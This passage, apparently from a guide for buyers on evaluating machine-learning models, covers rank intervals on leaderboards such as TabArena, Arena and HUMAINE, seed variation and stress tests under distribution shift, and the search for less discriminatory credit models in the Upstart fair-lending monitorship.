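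Their method begins with an ordinary rank interval for the model on each of $N$ tasks. It sorts the best possible ranks from these intervals, sorts the worst possible ranks separately, and takes one value from each list. If the new task comes from the same population as the others, its own interval is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the method therefore takes the values at positions

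$$\left\lfloor (N+1)\,\frac{\alpha}{2} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lceil (N+1)\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) \right\rceil .$$

The guaranteed coverage is 1 minus $\alpha$ and minus the error rate of the intervals for the individual tasks.

They applied this method to TabArena, a benchmark that compares 44 models on 51 datasets of tabular data, such as customer records. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model's prediction interval runs from the 13th of its 51 best possible ranks to the 39th of its 51 worst possible ranks, with each set sorted in ascending order. Because the intervals for the individual datasets have an error rate of 5%, the method guarantees only that the prediction interval will contain a model's rank on at least 45% of new datasets. Coverage is usually higher. In simulations without ties or correlations between models, it was between 73% and 99%.

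A buyer would normally want a stronger guarantee, but that would make the intervals much less useful. Guaranteeing 90% coverage requires lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05. Each interval then runs from the model's best rank to its worst across all 51 datasets, so a single unusual dataset could determine either end.

TabArena's own leaderboard ranks models by an Elo rating across all datasets. One version of KNN, a simple method that predicts from the most similar past cases, had a higher Elo rating than five other models. The prediction intervals, however, put every version of KNN at the bottom, so a buyer should expect KNN to do badly on new data.

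Two of the leading models had identical prediction intervals, but their intervals on individual datasets differed. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had wide intervals on most datasets, so its exact rank on them was uncertain. RealMLP, a neural network, had narrow intervals on some datasets and wide ones on others. On an airline customer satisfaction dataset, for example, RealMLP's interval had width 1 and CatBoost's had width 6.

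RealMLP's intervals were narrower on regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and CatBoost's were narrower on tasks with several categories. Neuhof and Benjamini infer that RealMLP would probably beat CatBoost on a new regression dataset. This doesn't follow from the widths alone, because a model ranked near the bottom can also have a narrow interval. A buyer should look at where the two models' intervals lie on similar datasets, or compare the two directly.

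### Why the bootstrap fails when models tie

The bootstrap is a popular shortcut. It draws random samples from the observed results, ranks the models in each sample and reports the range that contains most of each model's ranks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests with Holm's correction contained the true ranks 98% of the time even with ties.

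The bootstrap fails because it treats the observed order as the true one. Suppose ten models are equally good. They tie for positions 1 to 10, so a correct interval for any of them must include all ten positions. One model will come first in the data by luck. It keeps most of its lead in samples drawn from those data, so it rarely comes last, and its interval stops well short of 10.

Requiring a model's interval to include every rank it shares with tied models is strict, but it suits a buyer's decision. If the top ten models are equal, an interval of 1 to 4 for one of them would wrongly suggest that it is better than some of the others. The pairwise method avoids this mistake, but its intervals are wider. When there were no ties, they covered the true ranks 99.9% of the time, which is more than necessary.

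### Arena's votes with corrected intervals

The same method works on votes, with Bradley–Terry scores in place of accuracy. Neuhof and Benjamini applied it to a public set of 140,000 Arena votes, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each. The corrected intervals were the same as the ranges from Arena's method for about half the models and wider for nearly all the others, usually by a few places.

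| Model | Rank | Arena's range | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 2 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental version | 7 | 2–8 | 2–8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 14–24 | 11–24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, released version | 38 | 35–40 | 35–40 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place was secure, but the votes didn't give a reliable order for the models below it. A buyer who couldn't use Gemini had little reason to prefer o3 to a cheaper model ranked sixth. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick also remained separated after the correction, with their intervals 27 places apart.

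### Intervals that depend on the prompt

A model's overall interval can be wide because there are too few votes, or because the model is good at some things and bad at others. Avelar Menendez and colleagues separated these two causes by letting each model's strength depend on the prompt. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, a model has a basic strength plus an adjustment for each label on the prompt, such as "code" or "creativity". Most prompts have several labels, and the formula adds up the adjustments. The method then calculates rank intervals for any combination of labels.

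The comparison on Arena votes covered ten models. Grok-4 ranked first for creative prompts and last for complex coding prompts, and each interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked ninth for creative prompts, with an interval of 4 to 10, and second for complex coding prompts, with an interval of 1 to 3. A company choosing a coding assistant would not see this difference in an overall ranking.

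Most of the other differences were less certain. For example, DeepSeek-R1 came first for problem solving, but its interval ran from 1 to 8. The paper's main tables contain 100 intervals, one for each of ten models on each of ten labels, and each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rank. Around five could be wrong, so a surprising result for one model on one label needs a further test.

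The researchers also looked at prompt length, using an older set of about 55,000 votes on five models. For prompts shorter than 240 tokens (words or parts of words), an early version of GPT-4 was clearly first. The intervals widened as prompts got longer, and beyond 1,127 tokens every model's interval ran from 1 to 5. These votes therefore can't help a buyer choose a model for long documents, though the five models may still differ in how well they handle them.

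### Expected rank and the probability of being best

HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research company Prolific, uses the Bayesian approach that Demšar and others recommended in 2016. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant held a conversation of at least three turns with two unnamed models at once, then chose a winner or a tie on five questions. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

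They fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties. If $\eta$ measures the first model's advantage over the second and $\nu$ measures how readily people call a tie, then

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu} .$$

Many sets of strengths could have produced the votes. A Bayesian analysis draws thousands of these sets, the more plausible ones more often, and ranks the models in each. A model's expected rank is its average rank over the draws, and its probability of being best is the share of draws in which it comes first. A model that is first in 60% of draws, second in 30% and fourth in 10% has an expected rank of 1.6 and a 60% probability of being best.

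Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being best. The probability had been about 97% at the launch in September 2025, when there were 27 models, according to Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025). A probability of being best is easier to use than a rank interval because most buyers want to know which model is best. But it doesn't measure how much better the model is. With enough votes, a model that people prefer only 51% of the time could have a 99% probability of being best.

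The ranking also depended on who voted. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, so noise probably explains part of these differences. But the political and ethnic groups were about as small as the age groups, so noise probably doesn't explain why age mattered more.

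People found some qualities much harder to compare than others. They called a tie in 65% of votes on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of votes on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similar on trust, ethics and safety, or that ordinary conversations rarely test these qualities. Either way, a company that cares about safety would learn more from tests designed to provoke unsafe answers.

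Magistral Medium also shows how much these intervals leave out. On HUMAINE, it was in the group just below the top two of 28 models. In the Arena votes, the same version came last of 45, with a corrected interval of 44 to 45. The participants, conversations and rival models all differed, and each ranking could be accurate for its own voters. Both intervals measure only the noise within one set of votes, so a buyer could not have learned from either that a different group of people would rank the model so differently.

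## Models with equal test accuracy that fail differently in use

Rank intervals show how much noise could change a model's rank, but they can't reveal a difference that the test items don't measure. Two models can score equally well on a test of any length and then behave differently with a new camera, a new hospital or a new group of users. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. The paper first circulated in November 2020, so its models are old, but later studies have repeated its basic experiment.

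### One pipeline, many random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines such things as a model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in the seed, checked that their held-out scores were nearly the same, and then gave them stress tests. A stress test checks for a particular behaviour that the application needs. The paper describes three kinds:

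- Stratified tests compare a model's scores across subgroups.
- Shifted tests measure its performance on altered data or data from another source.
- Contrastive tests change one feature of an input and check whether the output changes as it should.

For image recognition, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
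|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images but half a point apart on ordinary ones. Having too few test images can't explain the 11-point gap, since 50,000 images give a standard error of only 0.2 points. But every copy did badly on pixelated images, so a buyer who expected such images would have rejected all 50.

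In medicine, the team tested models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) performed similarly on the ordinary test, but their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Classifiers for skin conditions also varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall.

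For language, the team pretrained the model BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each version with 20 more seeds, giving 100 models per task. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are. The team measured each model's gender associations on this task by pairing sentences about a profession with the same sentences about a man or a woman, then correlated those associations with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 among models with similar test scores. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Developers can use this variation to choose, among equally accurate models, one that treats groups more alike.

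### Why held-out data can't separate the models

Two hypothetical models look for tumours in tissue slides. One relies on cell shape, and the other on a stain colour that happens to accompany tumours at the hospitals that supplied the training data. Both are right on 95% of slides from those hospitals. At a new hospital, where the colour is unrelated to tumours, the second model's accuracy falls to 50%.

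Held-out slides come from the original hospitals, so the true difference in accuracy between the two models on them is zero. Adding more slides would only narrow the confidence interval around zero.

Choosing the most accurate of several such models helps only if accuracy is correlated with the stress score. If both follow a bell curve and have correlation $\rho$, the most accurate of $N$ models should exceed the average stress score by

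$$\rho\, c_N\, \sigma_S ,$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of the stress scores and $c_N$ is the winner's-curse constant from the section on Chatbot Arena, 2.25 for 50 models. For the pixelated images, a perfect correlation would give a gain of 5.4 points and a correlation of 0.1 a gain of about half a point. With no correlation there is no gain, and the choice amounts to drawing one of the 50 at random.

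A difference in test accuracy between models trained with different random seeds may be due to chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their lead was luck.

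Jordan found real differences between models trained with different random seeds, both when training was unstable and when the test data differed from the training data. The second finding agrees with D'Amour and colleagues, who found that such models differed mostly on stress tests.

### The case for trusting accuracy

There is strong evidence that accuracy on familiar data does predict accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them on both familiar and shifted data. On many pairs of datasets the results fell almost exactly on a line,

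$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% familiar accuracy gets 78% on shifted data, and one with 95% gets 87%. Both lose accuracy, but they keep their order.

The fit was often very close. $R^2$, the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a newly collected version of the test, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years, scored on the region where each model did worst. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training mostly moved models along the line. Miller and colleagues argue that when a buyer expects shifts of this kind, the most accurate model on familiar data is also the best choice for shifted data.

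Their study also contains large exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The variation persisted after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random seeds alone don't explain it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

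### How both findings can hold

A simplified case that Miller and colleagues analyse helps to reconcile the two results. It has two classes of data, each spread evenly around its own centre with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model separates them along a direction $\theta$, and the shift moves the centres by an amount $\beta$ in another direction $\Delta$. If both directions have length 1, and the shift also multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, then

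$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

The first term is the same for all models with equal accuracy on familiar data. The second depends on how closely the shift lines up with what a model relies on. With 10,000 features and a shift in a random direction, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.01, so the second term nearly vanishes and the models fall on a line.

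But a shift can also change a feature that some models use and others ignore, such as the stain colour. An accuracy of 95% on familiar data corresponds to 1.64 on the probit scale. With $\alpha = \gamma$, a model whose second term is zero stays at 95% after the shift, and one whose second term is −1.64 falls to 50%. Miller and colleagues saw about this range on Camelyon17.

The two studies also compare different sets of models. Miller's ranged from weak to strong. As with accuracy and robustness in HELM, a close fit across such a wide range can leave important differences between equally accurate models on a shortlist.

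### When the relation weakens or reverses

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes five patterns that can appear when models are plotted as points on a chart, with accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. The last column of the table adds what each pattern would mean for a buyer.

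| Pattern | Likely cause | Use of familiar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | A good guide |
| Vertical line | Underspecification | Can't separate the candidates |
| Flat line near the bottom | Severe shift | No candidate is suitable |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task | A poor guide |
| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead on the new data | Favours the wrong model |

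An earlier large study had found the first four patterns but never the falling line. Teney and colleagues found it on Camelyon17. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, changing the number of passes produced a trade-off between accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on new ones. When they plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all the networks together, the trade-off disappeared and the points formed a vertical line. They also found falling patterns on four of five other datasets.

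Models that are more accurate on familiar data can be more accurate on new data overall, yet less accurate on a large subset of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 1,800 models that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on X-rays from a new source was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000, about 77% of the total.

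A model can do better than another on average and still do worse on most patients. For example, if it does 2 points worse on 77% of patients and 20 points better on the rest, it is about 3 points better overall.

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for the subset with the lowest correlation using one group of models, then measured the correlation on another group so that the search alone would not guarantee a reversal. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none. The result depends on which models are compared. It weakened when the two groups had different architectures, and general vision-language models showed a correlation of 0.94 on a subset chosen this way. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove those models are robust, since the models may have seen the public images in training.

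A hospital would also find it hard to act on the subset. A condition labelled "Pleural Other" was somewhat more common in it (68% against 61%), but that difference is far too small to show which patients the more accurate model would serve worse.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark on which accuracy stays on the line is a poor test of whether models rely on shortcuts. They found this problem in most of the leading benchmarks they examined. Such a benchmark can still be useful to a buyer who expects the same kind of shift, but good results on it don't rule out a hidden shortcut.

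### Seeds and fine-tuning runs in language models

Repeating the seed experiment on a language model requires another full training run, so researchers have mostly used small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained ten versions of the Pythia model at each of five sizes. Performance was largely stable across runs, with a few outliers. The paper suggests that other researchers use these runs to check how reliable benchmarks are.

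An unreliable benchmark can make similar models look different. This could explain part of the spread in BERT's gender associations, but it can't explain the spread on pixelated images, where the test was large enough to measure each copy precisely. An evaluator should check that a second set of stress-test items gives the same result before treating a difference between seeds as real.

Differences between models trained with different random seeds may shrink as model size increases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of such models. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was weakest on rare tokens, so a test of everyday language may miss differences that matter in text with specialist vocabulary.

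Repeated fine-tuning runs can produce models with large differences in safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 on a test of harmful answers with one seed and 0.82 with another. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base model, and the seed affected only how much more.

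Differences between seeds can also exceed a benchmark's usual margin of error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers had been comparing training recipes without checking whether the same recipe would give the same score twice. When they changed only the seed, scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the usual margin of error for their 1,000-item benchmark, which was ±3.4 points. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect.

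Models with equal scores can also disagree on individual items. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures this disagreement with a separate consistency metric. Two runs that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the items. A company that retrains its model every month could therefore change the answers many customers get while its dashboard score stays the same.

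These studies don't show how much seeds matter in the largest commercial models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most models are released without versions trained from other random seeds, with Pythia and OLMo 2 among the few exceptions. Outsiders can compare only the versions that a developer releases.

### What the dashboard should show

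A buyer of a finished model gets the result of one training run, so they need stress tests of that exact version. The spread of results across random seeds matters more to a company that fine-tunes its own model or compares training methods. It also matters when a vendor retrains a model, because the new version can keep the old accuracy but lose a behaviour the buyer depended on.

To expose these differences, a dashboard needs:

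- a separate column for each stress test, with its error bar, since an average across tests can hide a failure on one of them;
- results for subgroups of the shifted data as well as the total;
- the lowest and highest score across seeds, and the number of seeds, wherever several runs exist;
- a chart of familiar against shifted accuracy, so that readers can see whether one predicts the other.

The chart normally requires labelled new data, which a buyer may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial substitute that needs no labels, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. When accuracy on familiar and shifted data followed a line, agreement between pairs of models followed the same line, but on datasets such as Camelyon17 neither accuracy nor agreement did. A buyer can therefore run several models on unlabelled data to see whether accuracy on familiar data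 is likely to be a useful guide. If it isn't, the buyer still needs labels to find out which model is better.

### Choosing stress tests before seeing the results

Someone who picks the stress tests after seeing the scores can make almost any model look robust. If two equally good models have even odds of winning each of ten independent tests, each model has a 99.9% chance of winning at least one.

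The choice of benchmark can change which model wins, even when everyone is honest. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark for shortcuts often did poorly on another. They advise using the benchmark most similar to the actual problem. A hospital about to replace its scanners should test models on images from the new scanners, because it would learn little from tests on pixelated photographs of animals. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural events that break old associations, such as a pandemic. Testing a diagnostic model on records from before and after a pandemic could show whether it depended on a pattern that no longer holds.

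The rule for choosing a model also has to be fixed in advance. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling shifted data is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. When the paper compared nine methods under consistent conditions, ordinary training matched the best results.

A buyer can first list how the inputs in use will differ from the test data, for example in equipment, dialect or document length. For each difference, the buyer sets a test, a minimum score and the smallest gap between models that would matter. The buyer should keep part of the stress-test data unused until after the choice, because the winning model's score on the rest will be somewhat too high. If the results suggest a new weakness, the buyer can write a test for it, but should run that test on fresh data before using it to change the decision.

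## Choosing among credit models: accuracy and differences between groups

Two credit models can predict defaults equally well and still approve different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity, and it is closely related to the underspecification described in the previous section. Lenders can therefore choose among equally accurate models, one of which may approve more people from a group that the others tend to reject. The monitorship of Upstart, a US company whose AI models approve and price consumer loans, documents a search for such a model in unusual detail. The law firm Relman Colfax tested Upstart's model and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

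### Equally accurate models and the law's three steps

In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in each group would repay it.

| Model | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 who would repay, 15 who would default | 35 who would repay, 5 who would default | 80% |
| Q | 40 who would repay, 10 who would default | 40 who would repay, 10 who would default | 80% |

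Each model misclassifies 20 people in each group. But P approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, while Q approves half of each.

Q is a less discriminatory alternative to P. The term comes from disparate-impact law, which covers policies that apply the same rules to everyone but disadvantage one group. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of a case. First, a rejected applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender can then reply that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative that meets the need equally well with a smaller difference between groups.

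A lender can look for such alternatives itself by building many models and checking each one's accuracy and approval rates. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a lender willing to make some effort can almost certainly find one.

### What the monitor measured

The monitorship resulted from a dispute about education data. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that some lenders charged people more if they had attended colleges serving mainly minority students. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let Relman Colfax test its model. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income.

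Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third report, compares approvals using the adverse impact ratio,

$$\text{AIR} = \frac{\text{approval rate of the protected group}}{\text{approval rate of the comparison group}} .$$

For model P the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. The monitor searched for alternatives if a ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. That threshold is stricter than the 0.80 rule of thumb in US employment law. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation across all applicants, and treated a result above 0.30 as important.

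Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90, but the public reports leave out the figure. The monitor also found pricing disparities for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the threshold of 0.30, although Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that it found none. A dashboard that shows only whether a model passes would also hide these disparities.

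The monitor measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, which combines errors in predicting default and early repayment. The formula is confidential, but a lower score is better. The monitor estimated the score by five-fold cross-validation, which splits past loans into five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

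### What the search found

An optimisation program tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings. The monitor ruled out any alternative model that created a significant new disparity for another group or significantly worsened an existing one. It also ruled out most of the remaining models because they were too inaccurate or didn't improve approval ratios, and concentrated on two.

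| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so both alternatives would have raised its direct income, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. The profit figures rest on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly, so any disagreement with that model counts as the alternative's mistake. This probably exaggerates the loss.

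The monitor also checked whether the alternative models would lead to more loans to people who couldn't repay. Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model did. Model 4 missed more of them, but it wrongly flagged fewer people who would have repaid.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, concluded that Upstart could probably have adopted Model 2. Upstart replaced its existing model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended using the same method on later versions. Because the approval ratios are confidential, outsiders can't calculate how much Black applicants would have gained for each point of accuracy lost.

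### How much accuracy a lender may give up

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how accurate an alternative model must be.

The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error had a standard error of 10 points. It proposed accepting any alternative whose average error was at most 10 points higher, because Upstart had been willing to use a model whose performance was that uncertain. Model 2 passed this test and Model 4 failed.

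Upstart instead compared the two models' errors on the same data, part by part, and tested the average difference. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts of the data are 470, 485, 500, 515 and 530, and the alternative's are 474, 490, 505, 520 and 535. The existing model's average has a standard error of 10.6 points, so the alternative, which is 4.8 points worse on average, passes the monitor's test. But the alternative is worse on every part by almost the same amount, so the average difference has a standard error of only 0.2 points and the alternative clearly fails Upstart's test.

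Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether the alternative is less accurate, for the same reasons that favour paired differences between language models. But it doesn't show whether the difference matters, which is what the monitor wanted to know. A standard error is a poor way to judge that because it depends on the amount of data. With 15 test parts instead of five, the monitor's allowance would have fallen from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely have passed. A lender with still more data would have had to reject Model 2, although its effect on the business would be the same.

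Setting a fixed margin in advance, based on the money at stake, would avoid this problem. Upstart already had one for ordinary updates. It typically required a new model to improve the error score by at least 1 point to justify the cost of switching. By that standard, 4.8 points is more than trivial. The monitor describes some less strict lenders that tolerate a 5% fall in their accuracy measure.

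The monitor had some evidence that small performance differences between models shrink in use. It trained a simplified model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified model on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. However, the test covered only one quarter, and the monitor had used the later loans when choosing the alternative's variables, which may have helped the alternative.

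Upstart argued that its business depends on having the most accurate predictions, because its investors are very sensitive to errors. The monitor replied that a lender will rarely adopt an alternative model if it insists on matching the existing model's measured accuracy, since the existing model was trained to do well on that measure. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

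### How far a simple search can reduce the gap

Laufer and colleagues tested a much simpler search on public data. They trained 10,000 versions of each model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on one set of people, and tested that version on another set. Their utility score rises with correct selections and falls with wrong ones. The table shows how the chosen version differed from the average version on the Adult dataset, where models predict who earns over $50,000 a year.

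| Model and search | Change in selection gap | Change in utility | Chosen version had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 points | −1.1 points (not significant) | 73% of searches |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 point | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |

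The random forest, the most accurate type of model, became fairer without losing accuracy, but only by about one percentage point. That comparison is with an average version of the model. A lender would normally start from its most accurate version, so switching could reduce accuracy. The 2,000 repeats behind the significance tests drew new models but kept the same test people, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new applicants.

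On a smaller dataset, German Credit, no search reduced the gap significantly. The gap was already tiny, and the searches found the best of 100 versions 0.4% to 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick would.

### What a search can and can't establish

A search for alternative models may find one that does well on the available data but fails on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that somebody who has the data can nearly always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no gap between groups on another, for example by memorising who repaid in the first and approving everyone in the second. In court, both sides have already seen all the data, so none is left for a fair test. They conclude that a judge has to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new applicants, and that no formula can settle this.

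They also examined two defences that a lender might offer. The first is that narrowing the gap always reduces accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would repay and 20 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight could approve all 70 of them plus 30 more from the second group, so that both groups had a 50% approval rate. It would approve 100% of those who would repay and 23% of those who would default (30 of 130). If utility is the first percentage minus the second, this lender scores 77 points, and any model scoring 77 or less has an equally good alternative with no gap. Real models rarely score high enough for this defence to work. But the calculation assumes that the lender knows who will repay, so it doesn't show that anyone could find the alternative from application forms.

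The second defence is that the search is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, but a lender with full information about the population can efficiently find one that comes very close. So the defence fails if the law requires only that an alternative be noticeably better.

A lender that searches honestly can also reject the model that later turns out to be fairest, as the last column of the table shows. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing lenders merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

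Lenders see repayment only from people they approved, so if a model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, no later test reveals the mistake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test starts by assuming that none does, so a negative result may only mean that there was too little data.

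### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Approval ratios are only one measure of fairness. Upstart separately checks whether its model overestimates how often a protected group defaults, a test of calibration within groups. A lender might also want error rates to be equal across groups, and the first section defines the fairness gap that measures this. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that these two aims conflict.

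Suppose a model gives each applicant either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and these predictions are exactly right in both groups. The lender approves everyone with an 80% chance.

| | Group 1 (100 people) | Group 2 (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Given an 80% chance | 50, of whom 40 repay | 20, of whom 16 repay |
| Given a 20% chance | 50, of whom 10 would repay | 80, of whom 16 would repay |
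| Base rate (share who would repay) | 50% | 32% |
| Would repay, but rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Would default, but approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

Although the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, the lender turns down 50% of reliable borrowers in group 2 and 20% in group 1. To lower group 2's rate to 20%, the lender would have to approve 48 of that group's 80 low-scoring applicants at random. It would then approve 62% of the defaulters in group 2, compared with 20% in group 1.

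The conflict is general. Let $q$ be a group's base rate, $v$ the share of approved applicants who repay, $t$ the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender approves, and $f$ the share of defaulters whom it approves. Among approved applicants, there are $(1-v)/v$ defaulters for each person who repays, so

$$f = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t .$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$ but different base rates, $f$ must differ unless the lender approves no reliable borrowers ($t = 0$) or no defaulters ($v = 1$).

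A dashboard can show both columns, but someone has to decide which one to use when choosing a model. Investors care about calibration because they need the predicted risk to be right, while reliable borrowers care about equal error rates because they don't want other people in their group to raise their chance of rejection. Neither measure guarantees equal approval rates between groups, and the approval ratio in the table is only 0.40.

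### The law after the 2026 rule

The monitor applied a legal standard that federal regulators have since abandoned. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. The regulation's official commentary used to warn that a practice could be illegal if a less harmful one reasonably met the same business need. In 2023, an official at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of compliance.

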